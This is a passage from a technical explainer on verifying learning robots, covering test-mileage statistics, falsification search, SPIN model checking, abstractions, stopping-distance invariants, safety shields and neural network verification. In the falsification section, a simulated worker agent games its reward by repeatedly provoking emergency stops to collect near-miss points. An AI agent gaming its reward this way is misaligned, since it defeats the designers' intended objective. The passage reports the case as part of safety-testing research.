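The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, counting each mile as a run and dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles that give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. For comparison, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

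These calculations assume that the chance of a failure is the same on every mile. Kalra and Paddock note that verifying changes in the cars' performance as they improve will take many millions of miles. The difficulty is worse for cars that continue to learn on the road, which they don't discuss. Every change to the weights produces a new controller, and the miles driven so far are evidence about the old ones, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. If each of the hundred cars learns from its own trips, they also have a hundred different controllers, and one cannot simply add up their miles.

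Miles driven by an earlier controller are still evidence about later ones if there is a limit on how much learning can change the failure rate. If a proof showed that no later controller could fail more than twice as often as the one tested, 550 million test miles without a death would be enough to show that the later controllers are no worse than human drivers. Limiting how far the weights can move is not enough, because a small change can have a large effect. For the simplified robot, a change from 0.81 to 0.79 is the difference between missing every wall and touching it.

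### Searching for failures

Most random drives are uneventful, so random sampling mostly tests easy cases. In falsification, a program searches for a run that violates the property, using the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, did this for a robot that carries parts around a car factory. They connected its real control software to a simulator and added a simulated worker, who could turn and walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot's controller was fixed, but the worker learned from rewards how to get hit. Coming close to the moving robot earned the worker up to 1 point per time step, and a collision earned between 100 and 200. Collisions did not count if the robot was stationary or the worker ran into it from behind.

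The simulations used three starting positions and three settings of the robot's laser scanners. They compared two versions of the learning search with random walking. Repeating everything three times gave 81 test runs of up to 20,000 attempts each. The better version found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one collision, the worker had learned to use a gap between the areas the laser scanners covered.

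The other version gave the worker the sum of all points earned during an attempt, and a series of near misses earned more than a collision would have. The worker would therefore step in front of the robot, wait for its emergency stop, step aside to let it restart, and repeat this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each attempt.

A search like this finds collisions but doesn't measure how often they happen, because the program deliberately picks unusual runs. Importance sampling can recover the rate if the engineer knows how much she has changed the odds. Suppose the wheels skid on one drive in 10,000, and she makes them skid on half of the simulated drives. Skids are now 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each collision after a skid counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. If 1,000 drives include 200 such collisions and no others,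 the estimated rate is one collision in 25,000 drives. With ordinary sampling, she would need about 75,000 drives to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. This only helps with dangers she has thought of, since making skids more common doesn't make unrelated collisions easier to find.

A simulation search can fail to find a collision that is possible. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types, for example by direction and speed. When the robot started behind the worker and had its larger scanner field, the better search found five of the nine types, but random walking found seven, so the search had missed at least two possible types. With the scanners on, no method found all nine types in any setting, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether the missing ones are impossible.

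The search is harder still for a learning robot. Each attempt in the factory study lasted at most 30 seconds, and the worker soon found out whether an action had brought a collision closer. To make a learning robot fail, the program might have to create a misleading experience in the first hour that causes a collision in the tenth, with little sign in between that a collision was getting closer. If the program found no failure in 60,000 attempts, the engineer could not even use the rule of three, because the attempts were not independent samples from the conditions that the robot will meet.

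## Checking every run of a model of the learning robot

Model checking covers every run of a model, including those that a search through simulations would miss. A model can have infinitely many runs, each endless, and still have only a few states. A program can therefore visit every state, record which states can follow it, and use this finite record to work out what can happen on an endless run.

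### A robot with six states

An invented robot, even simpler than the one with a single range finder, can be checked by hand. Its weight w starts at 0, and each collision adds 1. The robot avoids an "easy" obstacle, such as a wall it approaches at a slant, if w is at least 1. It avoids a "hard" one, such as a thin table leg, only if w is at least 2.

A state must include everything that affects what happens next, which here means the weight and the kind of obstacle ahead. A transition is a step from one state to a state that can follow it. In the model, the obstacles can come in any order, so after each encounter the model checker tries both kinds as the next obstacle.

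| Weight | Obstacle ahead | Result | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | easy | collision | 1 |
| 0 | hard | collision | 1 |
| 1 | easy | avoided | 1 |
| 1 | hard | collision | 2 |
| 2 | easy | avoided | 2 |
| 2 | hard | avoided | 2 |

The search begins with the two states with w = 0. Each leads to both states with w = 1. From (1, easy) the weight stays at 1, so the program reaches only states it has already found. From (1, hard) it reaches the two states with w = 2, which lead only to themselves and each other. The program has now followed all twelve transitions, two from each state, and no states are left to explore.

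Every collision raises w, and w never gets above 2, so no run contains more than two collisions. The robot hits the first obstacle it meets, may hit one hard obstacle later, and then never hits anything again. This holds for every order of obstacles and for runs of any length. FG(no collision), the claim that collisions eventually stop for good, is therefore true.

The same map refutes the claim that the weight eventually reaches 2. If only easy obstacles come, the robot stays in the state (1, easy) for ever. A model checker would print this run as a counterexample.

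In a simulation, the engineer also has to decide how often hard obstacles appear. If each obstacle has a 0.001 probability of being hard, then in about 82 per cent of runs (0.999^200) none of the 200 obstacles after the first collision will be hard. In those runs she would see one collision, then 200 obstacles safely avoided, with the weight constant at 1. She could easily conclude that learning had settled there, but the robot will still hit the next hard obstacle, which comes after 1,000 encounters on average.

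More runs would help her, because twenty such runs would all look settled less than 2 per cent of the time. But if hard obstacles had a probability of one in a million, even 1,000 runs would all look settled about 82 per cent of the time. The model checker follows the transition to a hard obstacle however rare it is, but she can't use it to find the transition's probability.

### A robot that forgets

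In a variant of the model, the robot can also forget. An easy approach at w = 2 lowers w to 1, perhaps because the designer wants the robot to lose reactions it no longer seems to need. The variant changes only one row of the table, but it makes FG(no collision) false.

An endless run that violates FG(no collision) contains infinitely many collisions. The robot collides in only three of the six states, so the run must visit at least one of those three infinitely often. The model checker therefore searches for a collision state that the robot can reach from the start and later return to.

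In *Model-Driven Software Verification*, Holzmann and Joshi describe how the model checker SPIN does this with nested depth-first search. An outer search follows one path until it finds no new states, then backs up and tries the options it left open. Whenever it backs out of a marked state, here a collision state, it starts an inner search for a way back to that state. Each of the two searches visits a state at most once, so together they take at most twice the work of a single search.

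For the forgetful robot, the inner search starts from (1, hard), where the robot collides and w rises to 2. An easy obstacle may come next. The robot avoids it but forgets, and if the obstacle after that is hard, the robot is back in (1, hard). The checker returns this path:

(0, easy) → (1, hard) → (2, easy) → (1, hard) → …

The first state occurs once, and then the other two alternate for ever, with a collision in each cycle. The program's loop may include an extra easy approach, depending on the order in which it tries the options. If a finite model violates an FG property, there is always a counterexample of this form, a path from the start into a loop.

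With random obstacles, a return to the same state would not prove that a simulated run repeats. The model checker, however, only has to show that in some run the robot keeps colliding for ever. Since the model allows any choice of obstacles, the same sequence of obstacles that returned the robot to a state once can return it there every time.

| Claim | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
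| The robot never collides | false | false |
| The weight never exceeds 2 | true | true |
| The weight eventually reaches 2 | false | false |
| The weight eventually stops changing | true | false |
| The collisions eventually stop | true | false |

Until the second collision, the two robots behave identically. The 82 per cent of simulated runs with no further collision therefore don't show whether a robot collides at most twice or may keep colliding for ever. With random obstacles, the forgetful robot collides about once in every 1,000 encounters in the long run.

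The loop also helps the engineer find a remedy. Making the robot forget more slowly is not enough, because if it forgets only after three easy approaches in a row, the checker finds a longer loop with one hard approach and three easy ones. Collisions become rarer but may never end. She could stop the weight from ever falling, but then the robot would keep reactions it no longer needs. Or she could guarantee that either hard or easy obstacles eventually stop coming in the arena, since the original forgetful robot collides for ever only if both kinds keep coming. If hard obstacles stop, a weight of 1 is enough, and if easy ones stop, nothing makes the robot forget.

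### SPIN and its language

Engineers write models for SPIN in the language Promela. *Modelling with Promela*, from the developers of RTEMS, an operating system for embedded computers, explains that a Promela model consists of one or more processes, each a sequence of indivisible steps. When several processes could take the next step, the model does not specify which one does. For the invented robot, one process could choose obstacles while another updates the weight. SPIN turns the model into a C program that carries out the search.

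Promela works with whole numbers, which is awkward for a robot that turns 10 degrees and drives 4.5 millimetres. Since version 4.0, SPIN has accepted C code inside a Promela model. The C code can calculate the movement with sines and cosines, while Promela supplies the free choices. Engineers can also include the program they will install on the robot, so they don't have to translate it by hand and risk making mistakes.

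SPIN must restore the earlier values of the variables in the C code when it backs up to try another option, which Holzmann and Joshi call tracking. It must also compare the current values with stored ones to recognise a state it has already visited, which they call matching. The engineer can have SPIN track a variable without matching it. SPIN then treats states that differ only in this variable as the same, so it has fewer states to visit.

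This can hide errors. Holzmann and Joshi give an example with two counters, x and y, that start at 0 and go up by 1 at each step. In one version, x goes back to 0 instead of reaching 3, and y goes back to 0 instead of reaching 4. The engineer wants to know whether x + y is always even, and has SPIN compare states only by whether the sum is odd or even. After the first step both counters are 1, so the sum is still even. SPIN matches this state to the starting state, stops, and reports that the claim is true. But two steps later x is 0 and y is 3, so the sum is odd and the claim is false.

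An engineer could make the same mistake with a learning robot by having SPIN match states by the robot's position but not its weight. If the robot returned to an earlier position with a larger weight, SPIN would treat this as a state it had already visited and would not check what the robot does with the larger weight.

Other ways of combining states are safe. Holzmann and Joshi model noughts and crosses, for which SPIN visits 5,510 states. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game, so they have SPIN match only one representative of each set of equivalent boards. That leaves 771 states, and the winning positions drop from 942 to 135.

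Their condition for safely combining states is that states treated as the same must agree on everything the property mentions, and if a step leads from one of them to some state, a step must lead from the other to an equivalent state. Computer scientists call such a match a bisimulation. Equivalent boards satisfy this condition, but the counters do not, because (x = 0, y = 0) and (x = 2, y = 2) are treated as the same state even though the next step makes the sum even in the first case and odd in the second.

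### The Glasgow robot

Ryan Kirwan, Alice Miller, Bernd Porr and Paolo di Prodi used SPIN to study a robot that learns to avoid obstacles. Model checking can deal with learning if the weights count as part of the state, because the robot is then an ordinary system with fixed rules. In the six-state model, learning is a change from one weight to another. In his doctoral thesis, *Applying model checking to agent-based learning systems*, Kirwan (2014) notes a common view that model checking cannot deal with learning. This view is understandable, because engineers normally give a model checker a fixed controller, and a learning robot does not have one.

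Kirwan's robot uses ICO learning, the rule that changes a weight only when the reflex signal changes. In *Model checking learning agent systems using Promela with embedded C code* (Kirwan, Miller and Porr, 2016), the robot moves around a fixed circular environment. The learning rule is inspired by insects, which learn to avoid obstacles in response to pain signals from their antennae. These signals correspond to the touch switches on the Stirling robot. To avoid losing accuracy, Kirwan built a highly detailed Promela model with embedded C code. In the 2016 paper, the C code calculates the robot's movement.

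Model checking can overturn an assumption drawn from simulation, as it did for Miller and colleagues. If the invented robot meets hard obstacles rarely enough, an engineer can simulate it for weeks and still believe that the weight settles at 1, while the model checker finds a second collision after visiting a few states.

A counterexample is easier to trust than a result that something never happens. The engineer can run the simulator with the same starting state and choices as the counterexample and see whether the failure occurs there too. If it does, she no longer has to rely on the model checker. When the checker finds nothing, she has no run to replay. Similarly, Holzmann and Joshi say that when people write models by hand, an error report often exposes a mistake in the model, but without a report the user may wrongly conclude that the program has no errors.

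Kirwan compared his models with simulation and made a strong case for using model checking to support the analysis of learning systems. Kirwan, Miller and colleagues published *Formal Modeling of Robot Behavior with Learning* in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2013. They write that novices usually cannot apply model checking and that it rarely works off the shelf, so they explain their two techniques, the embedded C code and an abstraction, in enough detail for other engineers to repeat them.

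### How the number of states grows

Once a model includes the robot's movement, the number of states rises quickly, because every new quantity multiplies it. The Stirling arena allows about 17 million combinations of position and heading, measured in whole centimetres and whole degrees. A weight between 0 and 1, rounded to hundredths, has 101 possible values, which brings the total to about 1.7 billion states. At a million states a second, a program would check them all in half an hour, and at 16 bytes each they would fill 28 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can handle.

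The learning rule also depends on signals from the recent past. A simple digital filter stores two numbers, and if each has 100 possible values, the total rises to about 17 trillion states. The same program would need about 200 days and 280 terabytes for a robot with one weight and one filter. The forty weights of the real Stirling robot, rounded just as coarsely, have about 10^80 combinations, not counting positions or filters.

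These figures are upper limits, because the program visits only states that the robot can reach. If every touch raises the weight by 0.1 until it reaches 1, only 11 of the 101 values occur. Under the ICO rule, each change depends on the timing and strength of two signals, so many more of the values are likely to occur.

RoboTool, RoboStar's modelling program, by default lets a real number take only the values −1, 0 and 1 during model checking. This causes errors in one of RoboStar's own examples, a robot that detects chemicals, because its model uses values such as −90, 90 and 180. The user can allow every whole number from −90 to 180, but this greatly increases the number of states. Three numbers with three possible values each have 27 combinations, while three numbers with 271 possible values each have about 20 million. RoboStar avoids this by replacing the numbers with a short list of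 named values.

The environment also adds states. A person who can stand on any square centimetre of the arena multiplies the total by 48,000. Obstacles that don't move add no states, but the result then covers only one layout. If each obstacle fills a single square of the one-centimetre grid, three identical obstacles can be arranged in about 18 trillion ways, which is too many to check one at a time.

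### Leaving out the map

Kirwan considers his main contribution to be an abstraction he calls agent-centric. An abstraction is a smaller model that stands in for a larger one, or for many at once. Kirwan and colleagues use theirs to verify multiple environments at the same time. The arena's outline is a fixed circle, so these environments presumably differ in their obstacles.

A robot with short-range sensors reacts only to what is near it. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, the group's later paper on an onboard robot planner, also relies on this. To respond to an obstacle, the robot needs to know only where the obstacle is relative to itself.

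To apply this idea to the simplified Stirling robot, we replace its position and heading in the state with the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle within 15 cm. The 15 distances and 180 directions, plus one value for "nothing in range", give 2,701 possibilities instead of 17 million. Multiplying by the 101 weights gives about 273,000 states instead of 1.7 billion, if we leave out the filter.

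The model has no map to determine what this robot meets after turning away from an obstacle, so it has to allow every possibility, including an obstacle at any point where one could come into range. A single check then covers all 18 trillion layouts, because anything that a layout puts in front of the robot is among those possibilities. The six-state model works the same way, since it contains only a weight and the next obstacle, with no arena.

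The saving shrinks when two obstacles can be in range together, as in a corner. They can occupy about 3.6 million pairs of places, and with 101 weights the model has nearly 370 million states. It still has fewer states than the model with the map, and it covers every layout instead of one.

### Why the proof carries over

A property that holds for an abstraction is useful only if it also holds for the detailed model. To show this, one proves that there is a simulation relation between the two, which has nothing to do with running a simulation. It pairs states of the detailed model with states of the abstraction and has to meet three conditions:

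- Every starting state of the detailed model matches a starting state of the abstraction.
- Whenever two states match, each step that the detailed model can take from its state has a counterpart in the abstraction, and the two new states match again.
- Matching states agree on whatever the property mentions, such as whether the robot is touching something.

Under these conditions, we can match any run of the detailed model, step by step, with a run of the abstraction that has collisions at exactly the same points. If a run of the detailed model had infinitely many collisions, the matching run would too. So if the model checker finds no such run in the abstraction, the detailed model has none either.

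The argument works in only one direction, because the abstraction can have extra runs that match no run of the robot. For example, a robot might drive around the hall of a flat, drop down a small step into the living room, and be unable to climb back up. The only hard obstacle stands beside the step, and the robot passes it once and afterwards meets only easy ones. Even if this robot forgets, it collides at most twice. But the abstraction that allows any obstacle at each approach still contains the loop of hard and easy approaches, so the checker reports endless collisions.

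Computer scientists call such a counterexample spurious. The engineer can detect it by replaying it in the detailed model, where the second hard obstacle never appears. She can then refine the abstraction by recording in each state whether the robot has passed the step. The refined model has four states before the step and two after it, and none of its loops contains a collision, so the proof succeeds. However, the proof covers only homes in which the robot meets a single hard obstacle and never returns to it.

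A simulation relation also can't show that something is possible in the detailed model. The abstraction might have a run on which the robot reaches its charging dock, even though a sofa blocks the way in the actual room. A bisimulation would also preserve claims about what is possible, because it requires each model to match every step of the other. But an abstraction that deliberately allows more behaviour than any one arena does usually won't meet this requirement.

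If an abstraction leaves out something that can happen, the model checker may "prove" a false claim. Suppose the flat also has a glass door, which the robot avoids only if w is at least 3. Then a robot that never forgets can collide three times, although the six-state model allows only two collisions. The model checker would still have searched the six-state model correctly. The engineer would find the mistake when trying to prove the simulation relation, because an approach to the glass door has no counterpart in the abstraction.

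Kirwan and colleagues prove that their abstraction is sound for their example system. They consider this step vital if people are to accept formal verification as useful, and note that it is often omitted. For a learning robot, it is probably also the hardest step to get right by intuition, because the abstraction has to allow for everything the robot might sense and every way this might change its weights.

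### Rounding the weights

A model checker that runs C code rounds numbers like any other program, so it may correctly report that a computed weight stops changing even though the weight in the equation keeps changing.

An engineer who wants fewer states will round much more coarsely, for instance to hundredths. But if every touch raises the weight by 0.004 and the model then rounds to the nearest hundredth, a weight of 0.50 goes up to 0.504 and back to 0.50. The model robot never learns, however often it hits the wall, so it has collisions that the detailed robot would avoid. If the model rounds up instead, a single touch raises the weight to 0.51. The model robot then learns two and a half times too fast, which can hide collisions that the detailed robot would have.

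The engineer can keep the simulation relation by letting each state stand for an interval of weights. If the exact weight is in the interval from 0.50 up to 0.51, a touch moves it to somewhere from 0.504 up to 0.514, which may be in the same interval or the next. The abstraction allows a free choice between the two, so it includes whatever the exact weight does.

But the model now contains a run in which the weight stays in the same interval forever, even though the robot keeps touching the wall. The detailed robot can't do this, because three touches add 0.012, which is more than the width of an interval. The checker will still return this run as a counterexample to the claim that the robot eventually learns to avoid the wall.

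The engineer can remove the false alarm by recording how many touches the robot has had since its weight entered the interval, and making the weight leave by the third touch. The count can be 0, 1 or 2, so the model needs up to three times as many states.

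## Proving that a robot will not collide while it is still learning

A model checker that examines a learning robot has to include the weights in every state, because they affect what the robot does next. If we only want to prove that the robot will not collide, we can often leave the weights out. Suppose a fixed program sits between the learned controller and the motors, and replaces any command that might leave the robot unable to stop in time. If the robot cannot collide whatever the learned controller commands, then it cannot collide whatever the weights are, even if they drift or grow for ever. G(no contact) then holds from the first second, without a proof that learning stabilises.

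Such a proof needs an invariant, and the usual one is that the robot always has enough room left to stop.

### Room to stop

Take a robot that drives straight towards a wall at speed v, with the wall a distance d ahead. If its brakes take b metres per second off its speed every second, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. The invariant is therefore

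d > v²/2b

A robot that stands still without touching anything satisfies this. Full braking preserves it, because every centimetre that the robot covers while braking also shortens its remaining stopping distance by a centimetre. Any other command has to pass a test first, since the controller won't decide again until the next control cycle, ε seconds later. If the robot accelerates at A for a whole cycle, it covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It must still have room to stop after that:

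d > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, by Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues, gives the same condition in a different form:

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. In one cycle at full acceleration, it covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s. It then needs 0.3025 m to stop. Both formulas give a total of 0.4075 m, so the robot needs about 0.41 m of clearance before it may accelerate. With a control cycle of 0.05 seconds, 0.33 m is enough.

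A robot with less clearance than this is not yet in danger, but it has fewer commands to choose from. In a refined model, Mitsch and colleagues let the robot choose any acceleration within its limits and use that value in the test instead of A. For the same robot at 1 m/s, this gives:

| Command for the next 0.1 seconds | Clearance needed |
|---|---|
| accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.41 m |
| hold speed | 0.35 m |
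| brake gently, at 1 m/s² | 0.30 m |
| brake fully, at 2 m/s² | 0.25 m |

The same distances work on curves, because a robot can't get further from its starting point than the distance it drives. But they can be larger than necessary. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m never gets more than about 0.64 m from where it started, but the simple test reserves 4 m for one second of driving. Mitsch and colleagues prove a second test for such cases, which measures how far the obstacle is from the circle.

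The software makes decisions in steps while the robot moves continuously, so a proof that covered only the moments of decision could miss a collision that happens between decisions. Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous motion. It can prove properties of the robot's motion without solving the equations of motion. KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

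Two features make these proofs useful for learning robots. The model doesn't specify how the robot chooses among the permitted commands, so the proof covers every controller that respects the test, including one that constantly changes. The model also represents speeds, accelerations and times as symbols, not numbers, so one proof covers all their values.

### Obstacles that move

No proof can guarantee that a robot will avoid every collision with moving obstacles, since somebody could run into it while it stands in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several kinds of safety, each under its own assumptions. The last column below gives the clearance our robot needs before it accelerates, if the obstacle is a person who moves at up to 1 m/s, reacts within half a second and can slow down at 2 m/s².

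| Guarantee | Assumption about obstacles | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety: the robot never touches an obstacle | They never move | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety: the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving | They have a known top speed | 1.06 m |
| Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves obstacles room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | 1.81 m |

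Passive safety requires the robot to allow for the person's movement until the robot has stopped. The robot may accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake for 0.55 seconds, and in those 0.65 seconds the person can come 0.65 m closer. Passive friendly safety adds the 0.5 m that the person covers before reacting and the 0.25 m that the person needs to stop.

A robot can pull out in front of a cyclist and still satisfy passive safety, as long as it is stationary at the moment of impact. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but the proof shows only that the cyclist is able to stop, which doesn't guarantee that she will. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to start with enough room around it, whereas passive safety holds whenever the robot starts from a standstill.

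A fourth notion, passive orientation safety, is for robots that cannot see in every direction. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, and obstacles that come from outside this area are responsible for avoiding it.

A robot that never moves would satisfy static and passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that a robot can reach a waypoint or cross an intersection while obeying such tests. These proofs concern what a robot can do if it makes the right choices, or what it will do with a particular controller, so they don't apply to a learned controller that keeps choosing badly. A robot with such a controller may never get anywhere useful, even if a safety test stops it from hitting a wall.

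### Barrier certificates

Let h be the room that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/2b

This quantity is an example of a barrier certificate, a function that is positive at the start, stays positive on every run, and is never positive in a collision. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't have to shrink towards a resting point, so the robot can keep moving and its weights can keep changing.

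A control barrier function h serves the same purpose without fixing which command the robot uses. From every state where h is positive, at least one command must keep it positive. Engineers often also require that h never fall faster than αh, where α is a number they choose, so the robot can approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly when near it.

For the robot driving at a wall, d falls at the rate v, and with acceleration a, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). The requirement then becomes

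a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 2 per second, b = 2 m/s² and v = 1 m/s, the robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² when it is 1 m from the wall. At 0.75 m it may hold its speed, at 0.5 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 m it has to brake fully. It therefore slows down gradually, whereas the test in the previous example has no effect until the last moment. However, this calculation assumes that the software can change the command at any instant. If the software decides only ten times a second, the calculation needs an extra margin, like the ε terms in the proofs by Mitsch and colleagues.

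*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, by Christopher Chandler, Bernd Porr and colleagues, warns that these methods tend to fail when the motors don't carry out commands reliably and the designer has not allowed for it. Finding a good function can also be hard. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes a method that is overly conservative because it works only with affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant). Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, which a straight line fits badly. If our robot had a top speed of 2 m/s, an affine function would have to reserve 1 m at 1 m/s, four times what the robot needs to stop.

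### Overruling the learner

A shield, or safety filter, is a program that applies such a test to a learned controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds one to robots that learn from rewards. At each decision, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Other shields act after the learner, replacing any unsafe command with a safe one. In both cases, the guarantee holds "regardless of how fast the learning process converges".

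While the learned controller's weights are still zero, our robot drives at the wall at a steady 1 m/s. At 0.37 m from the wall, the shield lets it hold its speed, because travelling until the next decision and then braking takes 0.35 m. At the next decision the robot is 0.27 m from the wall, and the shield brakes fully. The robot covers another 0.25 m and stops 2 cm from the wall. It might have turned earlier with other weights, but no weights could have made it hit the wall.

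An engineer can derive the shield from a proved model instead of writing it separately. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer showed how in 2018, as *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Their method produces a controller monitor, which checks each action against the conditions in the proof, and a model monitor, which checks whether the robot and its surroundings still behave as the model predicts. For the ground robots, Mitsch and colleagues generate a controller monitor whose main part is the clearance test, so the robot's computer only has to evaluate a short formula.

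An ideal shield would block only the commands that can lead to a collision. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, no procedure can compute such a shield for every system that combines software with continuous motion. Practical shields therefore also block some harmless commands, and even a well-designed one slows the robot down in tight spaces. With a control cycle of 0.05 seconds, our robot may drive at up to 2.08 m/s in a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, but at no more than 0.85 m/s through a door with 0.25 m of clearance.

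Shields also remove a conflict between safety and Q-learning's convergence theorem, which requires the robot to keep trying every action, including those that drive it into walls. With a shield, the robot only has to keep trying the actions on the shield's list. If the list depends only on the situation and never changes, the theorem applies as it would to an ordinary robot with fewer actions. If the theorem's other conditions also hold, the robot's table can converge without any collisions.

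### When nothing ever touches the robot

The Stirling robot learned from collisions, so a shield that prevents them also removes its learning signal. If the touch switches never close, the robot's built-in retreat never starts and, under the ICO rule, weights that start at zero stay at zero. With a shield that only brakes, the robot would drive up to the first wall, stop just short of it and stay there. It would satisfy both G(no contact) and G(no weight changes) without having learned anything.

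One solution is to use the shield's intervention as the reflex signal. Whenever the shield overrules the controller, the robot turns away as if it had touched something, and the learning rule uses the intervention as the late signal that an earlier signal should predict. The robot can then learn to turn before the shield acts. Once the interventions stop permanently, the weights also stop changing, by the same argument as for touches.

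The shield has to report which side the obstacle is on, as the touch switches did, and not only that the robot braked. It also intervenes before a touch would occur, which leaves less time for a warning. If the Stirling robot braked at 2 m/s² and decided every 0.1 seconds, it would need 9.6 cm of clearance to hold its speed of 0.45 m/s. Its range finders respond at 15 cm, so the warning could come as little as 0.12 seconds before the intervention, instead of a third of a second before a touch. That is barely more than one control cycle, so the robot would probably need range finders with a longer range.

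If a shield silently replaces "full speed ahead" with "brake", a robot that learns from rewards finds that full speed ahead near a wall has no bad consequences, and may go on choosing it. The robot is safe while the shield is there, but would drive into walls if an engineer removed the shield after training. To prevent this, the engineer can tell the learner which command the motors actually carried out, or subtract a small amount from its reward each time the shield intervenes. If she subtracts too much, the robot may learn to avoid doorways altogether, since a cautious shield intervenes there even when nothing is wrong.

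### Checking a network after training

Another approach is to let the robot learn in a simulator, stop the learning, and verify the resulting controller. The weights are then fixed, so the proof is about a single network.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives nine numbers: the distances measured by seven laser beams spaced 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The network processes them through two layers of 16 units, then chooses to drive forward, turn left or turn right.

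They trained networks with three learning methods, using 52 random seeds per method, and saved each network at five stages of training. This gave 780 networks. Each had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training, so success rate gave no reason to prefer one to another.

They then checked six properties of each network. Three were about collisions within one step, and tested whether the network ever drives the robot forward when an obstacle is close ahead, or slightly to the left or right, and another direction is free. The other three were about getting stuck, either by alternating between left and right turns for ever or by spinning on the spot in either direction.

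A verification program called Marabou searched for sensor readings that would make the network fail. Each of the 32 units in the two layers outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to weighted sums of its inputs, which a program can analyse exactly. There are about 4.3 billion possible patterns of zero and non-zero units, but verifiers can usually rule out large groups of them at once. If no pattern contains a failure, the property holds for every reading that fits the description, including readings absent from training.

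Of the 780 networks, 752 could collide within one step in at least one of the three situations. Only two networks passed all six checks, and both were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that limits how much the network changes in each round of training. All 260 networks trained with DDQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks, failed both the collision checks and the check for alternating turns.

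A network can have a success rate of 96 per cent and still fail the collision check, because the verifier needs to find only one bad reading, which may hardly ever occur in a real room. Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on the physical robot, but the checks don't show how often they would happen. A faster method, which follows the network's gradients towards bad readings, found 1,421 collision failures where the verifier found 2,126, and it can never show that a network has none.

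The loop checks can refute a liveness property with a finite computation. Amir and colleagues chose a turning angle of 30 degrees, the same as the angle between the beams, so six of the seven readings shift by one place after each turn. If a left turn and then a right turn bring the robot back to the same readings, it must repeat the two turns forever, because the network is deterministic. A full spin takes 12 turns, so the verifier has to analyse 12 copies of the network at once. Nearly 29 per cent of these checks reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

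The two networks that passed the collision checks are still not proved to be free of collisions, because the checks cover only a single step and only obstacles that a beam detects. At 20 cm from the robot, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart, so a table leg could stand between them. One of the two networks also drove forward only when an obstacle was twice as far away as the other network required.

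### When the weights change again

If learning resumes, the first update changes the network, and the proof no longer applies. The new network may well have the same property, but further training can also destroy it. Amir and colleagues compared the five stages from each seed and looked for networks that had passed a check for spinning on the spot but failed it after more training. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with a method called Reinforce and one with PPO.

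The controller could be checked again after each change, but the one-step collision checks usually took seconds, which is too slow for a robot that changes its weights ten times a second. The robot could instead train a copy of its controller in the background and switch to the copy only after it has passed the check. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) builds verification into learning in a similar way. Its system, REVEL, calls a verifier repeatedly during learning, so that every intermediate controller is safe even on the worst inputs, and it updates the shield as learning proceeds.

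Switching between controllers can be dangerous even if each one has been verified. Suppose one controller drives at up to 2 m/s and starts to brake fully 1.25 m from a wall, while another never exceeds 0.5 m/s and starts to brake at 15 cm. Both are safe on their own if they brake at 2 m/s². But if the slow controller takes over when the robot is 0.6 m from the wall, still moving at about 1.2 m/s, and keeps that speed until 15 cm, the robot will crash because it needs 35 cm to stop. Each controller has its own invariant, and the switch violates the slow controller's. If all the controllers preserve the same invariant, the robot can switch between them at any time. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* describes an early use of this idea by Perkins and Barto, in which a robot learns only when to switch between controllers that are safe in any order.

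The engineer can also check a range of weights instead of a single value, as with the weight intervals in model checking. For the simplified robot with one range finder, a proof that covers all weights from 0.85 to 0.95 holds until learning moves the weight outside that range. A wider range means fewer new checks, but the proof is more likely to fail because it has to cover more controllers.

When a robot's motion is too complicated for an invariant to be written by hand, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) includes learned Lyapunov and barrier functions among the main techniques for learned controllers. A learned certificate proves nothing until a verifier has confirmed that its conditions hold at every state, because it could meet them at a million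 sampled states and fail at one between them. When the verifier finds such a state, the engineer can add it to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again.

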